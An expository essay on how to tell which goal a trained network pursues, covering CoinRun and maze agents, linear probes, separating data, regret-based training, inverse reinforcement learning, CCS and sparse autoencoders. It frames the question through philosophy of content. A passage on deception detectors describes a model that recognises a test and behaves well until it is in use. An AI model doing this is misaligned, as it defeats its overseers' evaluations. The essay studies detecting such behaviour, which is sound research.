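Philosophers have long had trouble explaining what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. The corresponding question for a network is what its goal is, and so far the answer has seemed obvious if only we could see the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. A fox in poor light may cause the same thought. We would like to call that a mistake, but the thought could equally be about "dogs or foxes", which would make it correct. The philosopher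 Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets moved past it. Philosophers disagree about whether what goes on in the frog's brain is about flies or about small dark moving things. Fodor argued that evolution can't settle this. Frogs have the reflex because it got their ancestors fed, but where those ancestors lived, the small dark moving things were flies, so natural selection favoured snapping at flies exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things. This is very close to the CoinRun argument, with natural selection in place of reward.

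A CoinRun agent has more than two candidate goals. The table lists four, with the states that would satisfy each.

| Candidate goal | Coin reached at the end | Coin reached mid-level | End reached without coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Yes | Yes | No |
| The end | Yes | No | Yes |
| A coin at the end | Yes | No | No |
| A coin or the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first column occurs in training. Even an agent that always stopped at a moved coin might have the goal "a coin or the end", and one would have to test it on a level without a coin to find out whether it does.

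Dretske's theory, on which the learning period fixes a state's content, has already failed to separate the coin from the end of the level. As the philosopher Stich summarises it, an inner state that indicates some condition comes to cause a movement, through conditioning, because it indicates that condition. Indicating the condition is then its function. This could almost describe reinforcement learning, but the theory requires a fact about which condition explains why the state came to cause the movement.

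Dretske also discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. According to lecture notes from the University of Houston, the magnets' direction covaries with the Earth's magnetic field, with "down" and with the direction of oxygen-free water, where the bacteria thrive. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere follows its magnets up towards the oxygen, much as the CoinRun agent runs past the coin. This counts against saying that the magnets represent the direction of the water, even though their function is to find it.

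### Hoverflies and rats

Ruth Millikan gave the most detailed defence of the view that history determines content. Her paper *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) starts from Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Their sums fit the rule "plus", but they also fit "quus", which gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant plus rather than quus.

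Millikan illustrates this with the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off to intercept passing females. It calculates its turn from the position and speed of the female's image on its retina. Suppose no female's image ever moved clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then every successful chase in history also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the hoverfly rule except that the fly does nothing when the image moves clockwise at those speeds. Millikan replies that the exception plays no part in explaining why the fly's ancestors caught females. The explanation is just as good without it, so following the quoverfly rule was never the fly's purpose.

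This is a reasonable answer to contrived rules such as "the coin on ordinary levels and the wall on all others". It helps less with "coin" and "end", since neither is a contrived version of the other. One could say that the coin explains the reward, because the game rewards touching coins and nothing else. On that view, the agent's purpose is the coin, and running past it is a malfunction. Millikan's hoverfly similarly fails to catch a female when it chases a distant bird, even though it correctly follows its rule about images on the retina, which is a means to catching females.

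But on that reading, the coin network and the wall network would have the same purpose if they shared a training history, so knowing the agent's purpose would not help predict what it will do when the coin moves.

Millikan's account of learned purposes fits the case better. A rat that falls ill after eating will avoid anything that tastes like what it ate. If it ate soap before catching an infection, it acquires the purpose of avoiding things that taste like soap, even if soap is harmless. If it ate corn and there is nothing else to eat, it can starve. A learned purpose can thus work against the purpose for which the learning mechanism evolved.

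At that one meal, the taste of the soap coincided with its look and with the place where the rat found it. The rat later avoids the taste, but not food that merely looks the same or lies in the same place, because its learning mechanism has an inductive bias towards taste. Researchers know this because they offered rats food that had some of those features but not others. Nobody has a comparably simple rule for predicting which of several coinciding features a network trained by gradient descent will learn.

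Other philosophers think a signal's meaning depends on how its receivers use it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of monkeys responding to an alarm call, and holds that their response determines what the call means. In a network, the later layers would then determine what an activation represents. Fodor proposed that a thought means "dog" since foxes trigger it only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if foxes didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the proposed solutions has won general agreement.

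### Goals that are partly outside the network

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from difficulties of this kind that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that measures of goal-directedness capture how well some formal model fits a system.

One of their arguments is that a goal can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want this piece or any piece, now or later, the whole cheese or only the protein in it. Whatever list of conditions describes the goal, one can add another and ask whether the mouse wants that too. Another argument is that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, so there may be no common internal sign for a probe to find. This is the reverse of the silent-unit problem, in which different goals look identical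 inside. In their own test, classifiers that read the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks could not tell which of two tasks each network had learned.

They also argue that a network's goal can depend partly on things outside the network. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Its goal would be cheese partly because the yellow things around it are cheese. Similarly, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, even if the astronaut doesn't know they are the same. If this is right, someone could know everything about a network's activations and weights and still not know how to describe its goal.

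The obvious reply is that how the mouse would behave in untried situations settles the matter. For example, we could put a yellow block in one corner and white cheese in another, and see where the mouse goes. *Dretske's Compass* discusses a similar case. A compass needle indicates magnetic north. If polar bears happen to be there, the needle also points towards them, but it doesn't indicate them, because it wouldn't move if they left.

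This reply works well for the coin and the end of the level. The weights determine what the network would do on any level, so there is a fact about whether it would stop at a moved coin, even if nobody ever moves one. That remains true however finely we distinguish between goals. An agent that runs to every moved coin may be after coins or after anything round and yellow, and only further tests would show which, but it is clearly not after the wall. If the concern is what the agent will do, it may not matter much whether we call the mouse's goal "cheese" or "something yellow", once we know how it behaves when the two are separated.

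However, dispositions alone don't determine a goal. Millikan agrees with Kripke that they don't settle what a person means by "plus", because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Similarly, a CoinRun agent may be disposed to jump into a buzzsaw on difficult levels without having that as its goal. To infer a goal from dispositions, we need to set aside failures of skill and then find the goal that best explains the remaining behavior. Langosco and colleagues set such failures aside by counting separately the runs in which the agent reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. Brown and Young's results suggest that this approach can work for real networks, since their agents' choices between unfamiliar objects mostly fitted a single score per object.

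Sometimes neither "the coin" nor "the end" is a good description of the agent's goal, even though its weights determine exactly what it does on every level. Suppose the silent unit in the coin network could never exceed 10. With the wall at 60 and the coin at 58, the agent would run to the coin. With the wall still at 60 and the coin at 25, it would run to 49, where there is neither a coin nor a wall.

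## What counts as data that separates the two goals

An agent's weights determine what it would do if the coin moved, but ordinary levels never bring this out. Other data might, though not every unusual level or image will help. To separate two hypotheses about a network's goal, data must meet three conditions:

1. The two hypotheses predict different labels in at least some of the cases.
2. The labels come from a source that does not presuppose either hypothesis.
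3. The network processes these cases with the same internal mechanism that it uses in training.

Ordinary CoinRun levels fail the first condition.

The labels must come from an independent source. If a researcher runs the 99% "coin" probe on levels with moved coins and uses its outputs as labels for a new probe, the new probe will copy whatever the old one followed, so their agreement is not evidence of which goal either one tracks. Labeling a run "pursued the coin" because the designers rewarded coins would be just as circular.

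Whether the mechanism is the same is the hardest of the three to check. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, and activations from such a run would reveal little about what it pursued when it could see properly. It is a good sign if an agent keeps its skill, but parts of the network may still behave differently. jbkjr and Langosco looked for visual features in the CoinRun network that *Understanding RL Vision* had examined. On ordinary levels, one feature clearly detected coins. On levels with randomly placed coins, several features responded to images containing coins, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none detected coins independently of context.

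Jacob Hilton, who worked on *Understanding RL Vision*, pointed out in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post that they had changed two things at once. The network had learned on the original CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from a later version that looks slightly different. He added that if the network's value estimate responds less to a moved coin, either the early layers detect the coin less strongly or the later layers give it less weight. The moved coin fully engages the coin detector from training only in the second case.

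### Some hard cases

The table applies the conditions to five kinds of data a researcher might try. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training.

| Data | Do coin and end labels differ? | Independent labels? | Same mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the coin in the middle | Yes | Yes, from the simulator | Probably, if the agent still plays well |
| Ordinary level that ends early | No | Yes, from the simulator | Yes |
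| Picture of a coin and nothing else | Yes, for what is on screen | Yes, from whoever made it | Doubtful |
| Earlier checkpoint on ordinary levels | No | Yes, from the simulator | Unknown |
| Frame with the coin painted in elsewhere | Yes, for what is on screen | Yes, from whoever edited it | Yes, if the edit is seamless |

When an ordinary level ends early, both labels are 0 throughout. But the same run separates "coin reached" from "episode over", which another agent might pursue. Whether data separate two goals therefore depends on which goals are being compared.

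A picture of a coin on a blank background clearly satisfies "coin on screen" but not "wall on screen". But the network has never received an image without a floor or a character, so its activations may be unlike any from training, and a probe's output on them could be accidental. The network will also output a move, but this isn't evidence of a goal because there is nowhere to go.

An earlier checkpoint may have different activations and play worse, but on ordinary levels its coin and end labels still coincide. Moving the coin makes the labels differ, but the result then applies to the checkpoint, and later training may have changed what the network pursues.

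A frame edited to move the coin can be as good as a real one. The CoinRun agent has no memory, so an edited frame that matches a frame from a real moved-coin level pixel for pixel produces the same activations. If the edit leaves a visible patch around the coin, the patch itself could affect the activations. The label must describe the edited picture because the coin is still at the end of the level in the simulator's state.

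Unedited frames can also separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues compared their critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This is good evidence that the critic had not learned to value the coin.

### Labels for the world and labels for the agent

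A simulator can easily label any state with facts about the world, such as "the coin is here" or "the character has reached the coin", without any assumptions about the agent. With enough levels where the coin has been moved away from the end, these labels show whether a probe tracks the coin or the end of the level. But a simulator has no record of whether the agent is pursuing the coin. That label has to come from what the agent does in states where the two goals require different moves.

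Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network from Langosco and colleagues that moves a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. Mini and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere and looked for "decision squares", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner divide. They ran the network on 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239.

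The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others it went to the corner, and in a few it went to neither. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps to get there.

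For this network, the label "is heading for the cheese" varies, so a researcher could fit a probe to it. But the probe might succeed just by detecting how far away the cheese is, since distance predicts the mouse's choice. The researcher would have to test the probe on mazes where the distances are similar but the mouse's choices differ.

A single run can also be misleading. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an invisible object into small mazes and found that an agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to something else. They therefore counted an agent as fully preferring one of two objects if it reached that object first in 80% of runs.

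Goal labels are even harder to get for language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when let out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably just learned to give them when it sees the name, and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

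Smith and colleagues recommend varying a model's situation, which also varies its beliefs, and measuring how its actions change. Establishing a label for the agent therefore requires a set of related cases.

### How many separating cases a probe needs

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of all states are separating cases, and the researcher draws $N$ states independently. The chance of drawing no separating case at all is

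$$(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

If one state in a thousand is a separating case, a random sample of 1,000 states has about a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 5,000 has about a 0.7% chance. A 95% chance of getting at least one requires about 3,000 states.

These figures are too optimistic for frames from a game, because frames from the same level are not independent. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, and the researcher records 5,000 frames by playing 25 levels of 200 frames each. The sample contains only 25 independent draws, and there is a 97.5% chance that none of the levels has the coin out of place.

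Even when the data include some separating cases, the probe may not fit them. If each state has probability $\varepsilon=0.001$ of separating the two goals, 5,000 independent states will contain five such cases on average. A probe that gets all five wrong and everything else right is still 99.9% accurate.

The usual penalty on large weights makes this worse. Take the earlier example in which the coin activation has size 1 and the end activation has size 3, and label every state by the coin. Let the probe minimise

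$$\frac1N\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,(w\cdot h_i)\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the hinge loss, a standard loss for maximum-margin classifiers. It is zero for a state that scores at least 1 on the correct side. To get the separating cases fully right, the probe has to rely on the coin alone, with weights $(1,0)$. To get only the ordinary states right, the weights $(0.1,0.3)$ are enough, and their penalty is a tenth as large. The best weights lie in between when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\lambda$ and both are small, and a character that has reached a moved coin then scores

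$$-0.8+1.8\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the score is $-0.62$, so the probe still classifies the coin as not reached, even though its fitting data included correctly labelled examples of this situation. The score becomes positive only when more than about 0.44% of states are separating cases (at least 23 of the 5,000). As the penalty shrinks to zero, a single separating case is enough, but only because this example has no noise.

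The researcher can give the separating cases more weight or collect more of them. The researcher should also keep some of them out of the fitting data and score those separately, as in the tests that exposed confounders in lie-detection probes.

### Moved coins in the agent's own training

Developers can also put separating cases, such as a moved coin, into the agent's training. Because these cases come with a reward, training on them produces a different agent, whereas adding them to a probe's fitting data helps to test the existing one.

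Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in even 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, made goal misgeneralization much rarer. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post noted that its frequency fell to about a third of what it had been, while capability failures became more common. Placing the coin randomly in more levels reduced goal misgeneralization further.

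They did a similar experiment with the mazes, training some networks with the cheese always in the top-right corner square and others with it anywhere in a larger region. The network trained on the single square went to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Mini and colleagues likewise report that the networks trained on one square or on a 2-by-2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region, but the network trained on the 5-by-5 region sometimes did.

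In the 5-by-5 training, the cheese was usually not in the corner square, so a mouse that only went to that square would have missed most rewards. The training data therefore did separate "cheese" from "corner square". Even so, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large, which somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues.

A possible explanation is that these data did not separate the intended goal from another one. A mouse that heads for the corner region until the cheese is close, and only then turns towards the cheese, would also do well on every training maze. This fits fairly well with the behaviour that Mini and colleagues observed. Ruling it out would require training mazes with cheese far from the corner.

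*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured more precisely how many separating levels an agent needs, by varying their share from 0.001% to 10% in three grid games. In one game the cheese is usually in a corner, in another it is usually on a dish, and the third is a version of the keys and chests game. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of the mixture in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Together with Langosco and colleagues' figure of 2% for CoinRun, these results suggest there is no general threshold.

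The paper also proves that ordinary training can fail. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average return. If at most 1% of levels are separating, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop while the agent still pursues the proxy.

The alternative is to choose levels by the agent's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible return on that level:

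$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that runs past the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner. A training method that looks for high-regret levels will therefore find the levels that separate the two goals and repeat them, even if no one knows what the proxy is. By a theorem in the paper, an agent whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable also has an average return within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

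In practice, the results depended on how well the method found levels that separate the two goals and estimated regret. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of levels were separating, and some did so with fewer. The strongest method, which altered existing levels and computed the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games even when only 0.001% of levels were separating. When the alterations could move the cheese, a method of this type worked with no separating levels in the original mixture.

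But usually nobody can compute the best return. A more practical version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. With this change, the same level-altering method did worse than ordinary training in the key game. High returns are rare on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there.

All these methods also assume that the reward is correct on the separating levels. The reward supplies the labels there, and a mistaken reward would train the agent towards the proxy, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who make mistakes in training.

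### What remains after the coin and the end

An agent that goes to the coin wherever it is might still be pursuing yellow objects, or whatever triggers the reward. One could test for this by adding a yellow gem, a red coin and a coin that gives no reward when touched. Each result would rule out some goals and leave others that still coincide.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to pass the line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned to follow colour rather than shape.

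Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this comparison. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both shapes were always visible and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

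The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid. On a black background, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred green. This choice also accounted for about half the variation in how strongly agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of which grid to use.

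These agents shared a training procedure and differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A test result from one agent may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way, so the researcher has to test the network in question.

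### Choosing environments to identify a reward

Researchers have studied how much this kind of testing can achieve in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the reward function may remain unknown. The first, representational unidentifiability, is that different functions can describe the same preferences. For example, if someone doubles all the rewards or adds 5 to each, an optimal agent will make the same choices in every environment. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is that the experimenter has only observed environments where two truly different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. This is the difficulty with ordinary CoinRun levels.

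In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square $y$ that lies on some of those paths. If the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's route can reveal that $y$ is rewarding too. Another arrangement reveals that the agent prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away.

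If the experimenter can build any environment at all, a short procedure removes the experimental kind of ambiguity completely. First the agent chooses between pairs of states. One experiment can contain many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst. Then, for every other state $s$, the agent chooses between staying in $s$ and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts $p$ until the agent is indifferent, at which point

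$$R(s)=p\,R_{\min}+(1-p)\,R_{\max}.$$

With $d$ states and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments needed grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments would be enough.

Real experimenters have fewer options. When they can only choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh prove that always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions is nearly optimal. They also simulated agents on 10-by-10 grids where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the experimenter saw only one maze, the estimated rewards had an average error of more than 5, even with the best of many mazes and fitting rules. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and notes that the ambiguity remains if a human and a machine cooperate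 in just one task.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose each new maze where their current estimate of the rewards is likely to perform worst. In one example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Observing the expert repeatedly in one maze would reveal only the nearest goal. After three mazes chosen this way, they had located all three goals and most of the lava.

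These results are encouraging for separating the coin from the end, but they don't remove the regress. Amin and Singh begin with a fixed list of states. If the list includes "coin reached" but not "yellow gem reached", no experiment can separate coins from yellow objects. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, but a trained network may lose its skill in an unfamiliar one. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for some mistakes by assuming only that the expert is more likely to choose better moves. No number of experiments can rule out an agent that values every state equally, because any behaviour is optimal for it.

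In practice, one can stop testing when the remaining goals agree in every situation that matters. If the agent will never encounter yellow gems in use, nobody needs to know whether it would prefer them to coins. But this requires knowing which situations will arise.

### Why not just watch the agent?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour without looking inside the agent, which suggests an objection to probing for goals. If a researcher needs levels that separate the two goals to find out which one a probe tracks, and the agent's behaviour on those levels already reveals its goal, the probe seems redundant.

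The objection is largely right for CoinRun, although a probe could help explain the agent's behaviour, for example by showing whether an agent that ignores the coin has detected it.

A probe would be more useful if researchers could fit and check it where behaviour reveals the goal, then use it where behaviour doesn't. Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction between flattery and strategic deception. Developers can measure flattery by observing what a model says and adjust its training accordingly. A model that deceives strategically might recognise the test and behave well until it is in use, so Smith and colleagues would like a detector that can work without behavioural evidence. Such a detector could also raise an alarm before a harmful action, whereas waiting for the behaviour would reveal the goal too late.

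This answer depends on the network using the same mechanism in both settings. A probe that predicts a mouse's choices at decision squares might not work on a model that is hiding its goal, which is where a probe would be most useful. Testing it there would require reliably labeled examples of models that hide their goals, and Smith and colleagues consider the lack of such examples the main obstacle to research on deception detection.

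The maze network at least allows a modest test, in which a researcher could fit a probe to the mouse's choices in some mazes and use it in others to predict, from activations at the starting square, which way the mouse will turn at the decision square. The three distances already predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse reaches the cheese, without access to the network's internals, so a probe would have to do better to justify using the activations.

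## Decoding without goal labels

A probe for an agent's goal needs labels from cases where the intended goal and the proxy do not coincide, and such labels are scarce. Several methods use few labels or none and look for structure in activations instead. No method can tell the coin network from the wall network using activations from ordinary levels alone, but if the data also include levels with moved coins, structure might make up for the missing labels.

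### Searching for consistent answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for the answers to yes-no questions in a language model's activations without being given any correct answers. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". Exactly one of the two is true. They record the model's activations for both, then subtract the average over all "Yes" texts from the first and the average over all "No" texts from the second, so that the final word no longer distinguishes them. A linear probe turns each set of activations into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average of

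$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still scored 83.8%. The activations evidently still contained the right answers when the model's output was wrong.

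The loss does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, which amounts to using one bit of information from the labels. (They also describe a way to settle it without labels in principle, using conjunctions of statements.)

### Truth is not the only consistent property

The case for CCS rests on the idea that few features other than truth satisfy this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-no property of the questions does. Let $h$ be any such property, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, with value 0 or 1. Set $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. The loss is then

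$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0,$$

which is the lowest possible value. A second theorem starts from any probe and any other set of answers one might want. On every question where the probe's answer differs from the wanted one, replace $p^+$ and $p^-$ by $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$. The new probe gives the wanted answers and has the same loss as before, in a slightly corrected version of the loss that treats "yes" and "no" alike.

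The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They had a language model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods, clustering and taking the direction of greatest variance, also picked out the word.

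Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with an opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. All the methods now predicted the opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though they note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies, but didn't include her opinion on the text. Nearly half the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies, while the other methods mostly predicted the right one.

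The random insertions made the two properties disagree in about half of the reviews, so the unlabelled data included cases that separated them. CCS still followed the wrong one, because its loss is the same for both and the inserted property was more prominent in the activations. Unlabelled separating cases are therefore not enough by themselves. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which tries to improve CCS, likewise observes that one would expect any binary variable to show the consistency that CCS looks for.

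Later methods have a similar weakness. In one test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the "right" answer was whichever mentioned the sun. The paper's method did no better than guessing, as expected, since nothing about the task would make a model connect quality with the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the prompts asked whether statements were factually correct, yet the labels from all but one method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

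CCS doesn't apply directly to a CoinRun agent, which receives images rather than statements. But if someone found a way to build suitable pairs, "coin reached" and "end reached" would both satisfy the loss perfectly, even on levels where the coin has been moved.

### Independent factors

Another idea is to recover the separate factors that generated the data, such as the positions of the coin and the wall, from the data's statistics alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the factors vary independently.

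The simplest case has two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each following a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors:

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent and standard normal, and one can compute the old factors from the new ones. Any program that draws pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can therefore be rewritten to draw the same pictures, with the same frequencies, from $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. A method that has only the pictures can't identify the original pair. The theorem shows that any independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor depends on all the old ones.

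Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels. They allow that a method can succeed in practice if its inductive bias happens to suit the data, but we can't confirm that it does from the data alone.

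Ordinary CoinRun levels are a worse case than independent factors. The coin's position is always the wall's position minus a constant, so there is only one factor to recover.

### Features that always fire together

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add an assumption of the kind Locatello and colleagues call for, namely that each input involves only a few of a large number of possible features. An SAE is a small network that rewrites activations $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $a_i$ from a learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

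$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i z_i a_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,\qquad z_i\ge 0,\quad \lVert a_i\rVert=1.$$

The first term measures how well the sum reproduces the activations. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the amounts $z_i$ at zero. Mixing features, as in the example with $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, usually increases the penalty because more of the amounts have to be nonzero.

There is good evidence that this assumption can partly replace labels. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if activations are sparse sums of features, larger SAEs should recover more of those features, starting with the most common. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 dictionary entries reappeared in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries.

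The basic form of Peng and colleagues' theorem requires that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. They point out that nothing can disentangle two features that occur together in every input.

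The penalty is lower when the coin and the end share a merged feature. Suppose reaching the coin adds 1 to one activation and reaching the end adds 3 to another, so every success on an ordinary level gives $(1,3)$. A dictionary with separate entries for the two incurs a penalty proportional to $1+3=4$. A single entry in the direction $(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$, which is also the direction of the maximum-margin probe, reproduces the activations equally well and reduces this to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. When the character reaches a moved coin, the activations are $(1,0)$, and their component along the merged direction is only 0.32. Reaching the end without the coin gives a component of 2.85. The merged feature would therefore mostly follow the end, but every ordinary frame that activated it strongly would also show a coin, so a researcher looking through those frames could easily name it "coin reached".

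Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the more general condition that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another feature is active. This also rules out nested features such as "dog" and "labrador". The optimal dictionary may instead contain "labrador" and "dog other than labrador", a pattern researchers call feature absorption. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a feature for words starting with S responds to 95% of them and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

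Absorption would matter in CoinRun if some levels had no coin. The character would then sometimes reach the end without getting a coin, but would never reach a coin anywhere but the end. By Dorrell's condition, an optimal dictionary could have entries for "end with coin" and "end without coin", but not separate entries for "coin" and "end". To learn separate entries, the SAE would also need levels where the character reaches the coin somewhere else.

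An imperfect correlation between features is less of a problem if the dictionary is large enough. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few entries mixes correlated features, because reproducing two features badly can give a smaller error than reproducing one well. With one entry per feature, their SAE separated two imperfectly correlated features. But in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b, some mixing remained even with 65,536 entries.

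*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the true features are recoverable under stricter conditions. One condition is that the share of a feature's appearances in which any other given feature is also present must be well below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, this threshold was 6.25%, and the share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. The coin and the end of the level fail this condition on ordinary levels because they appear together 100% of the time.

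Most of these proofs concern the best possible dictionary or one close to it, which trained SAEs may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features, some of them nested in pairs. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged two features into one entry, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. They reproduced the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times as many active entries as the true features required. Recovery also failed without nesting, so this setting may have been too hard for the plain type of SAE that Plascencia used. Still, an SAE trained on ordinary CoinRun levels might spread the combined feature over many entries instead of merging it into one.

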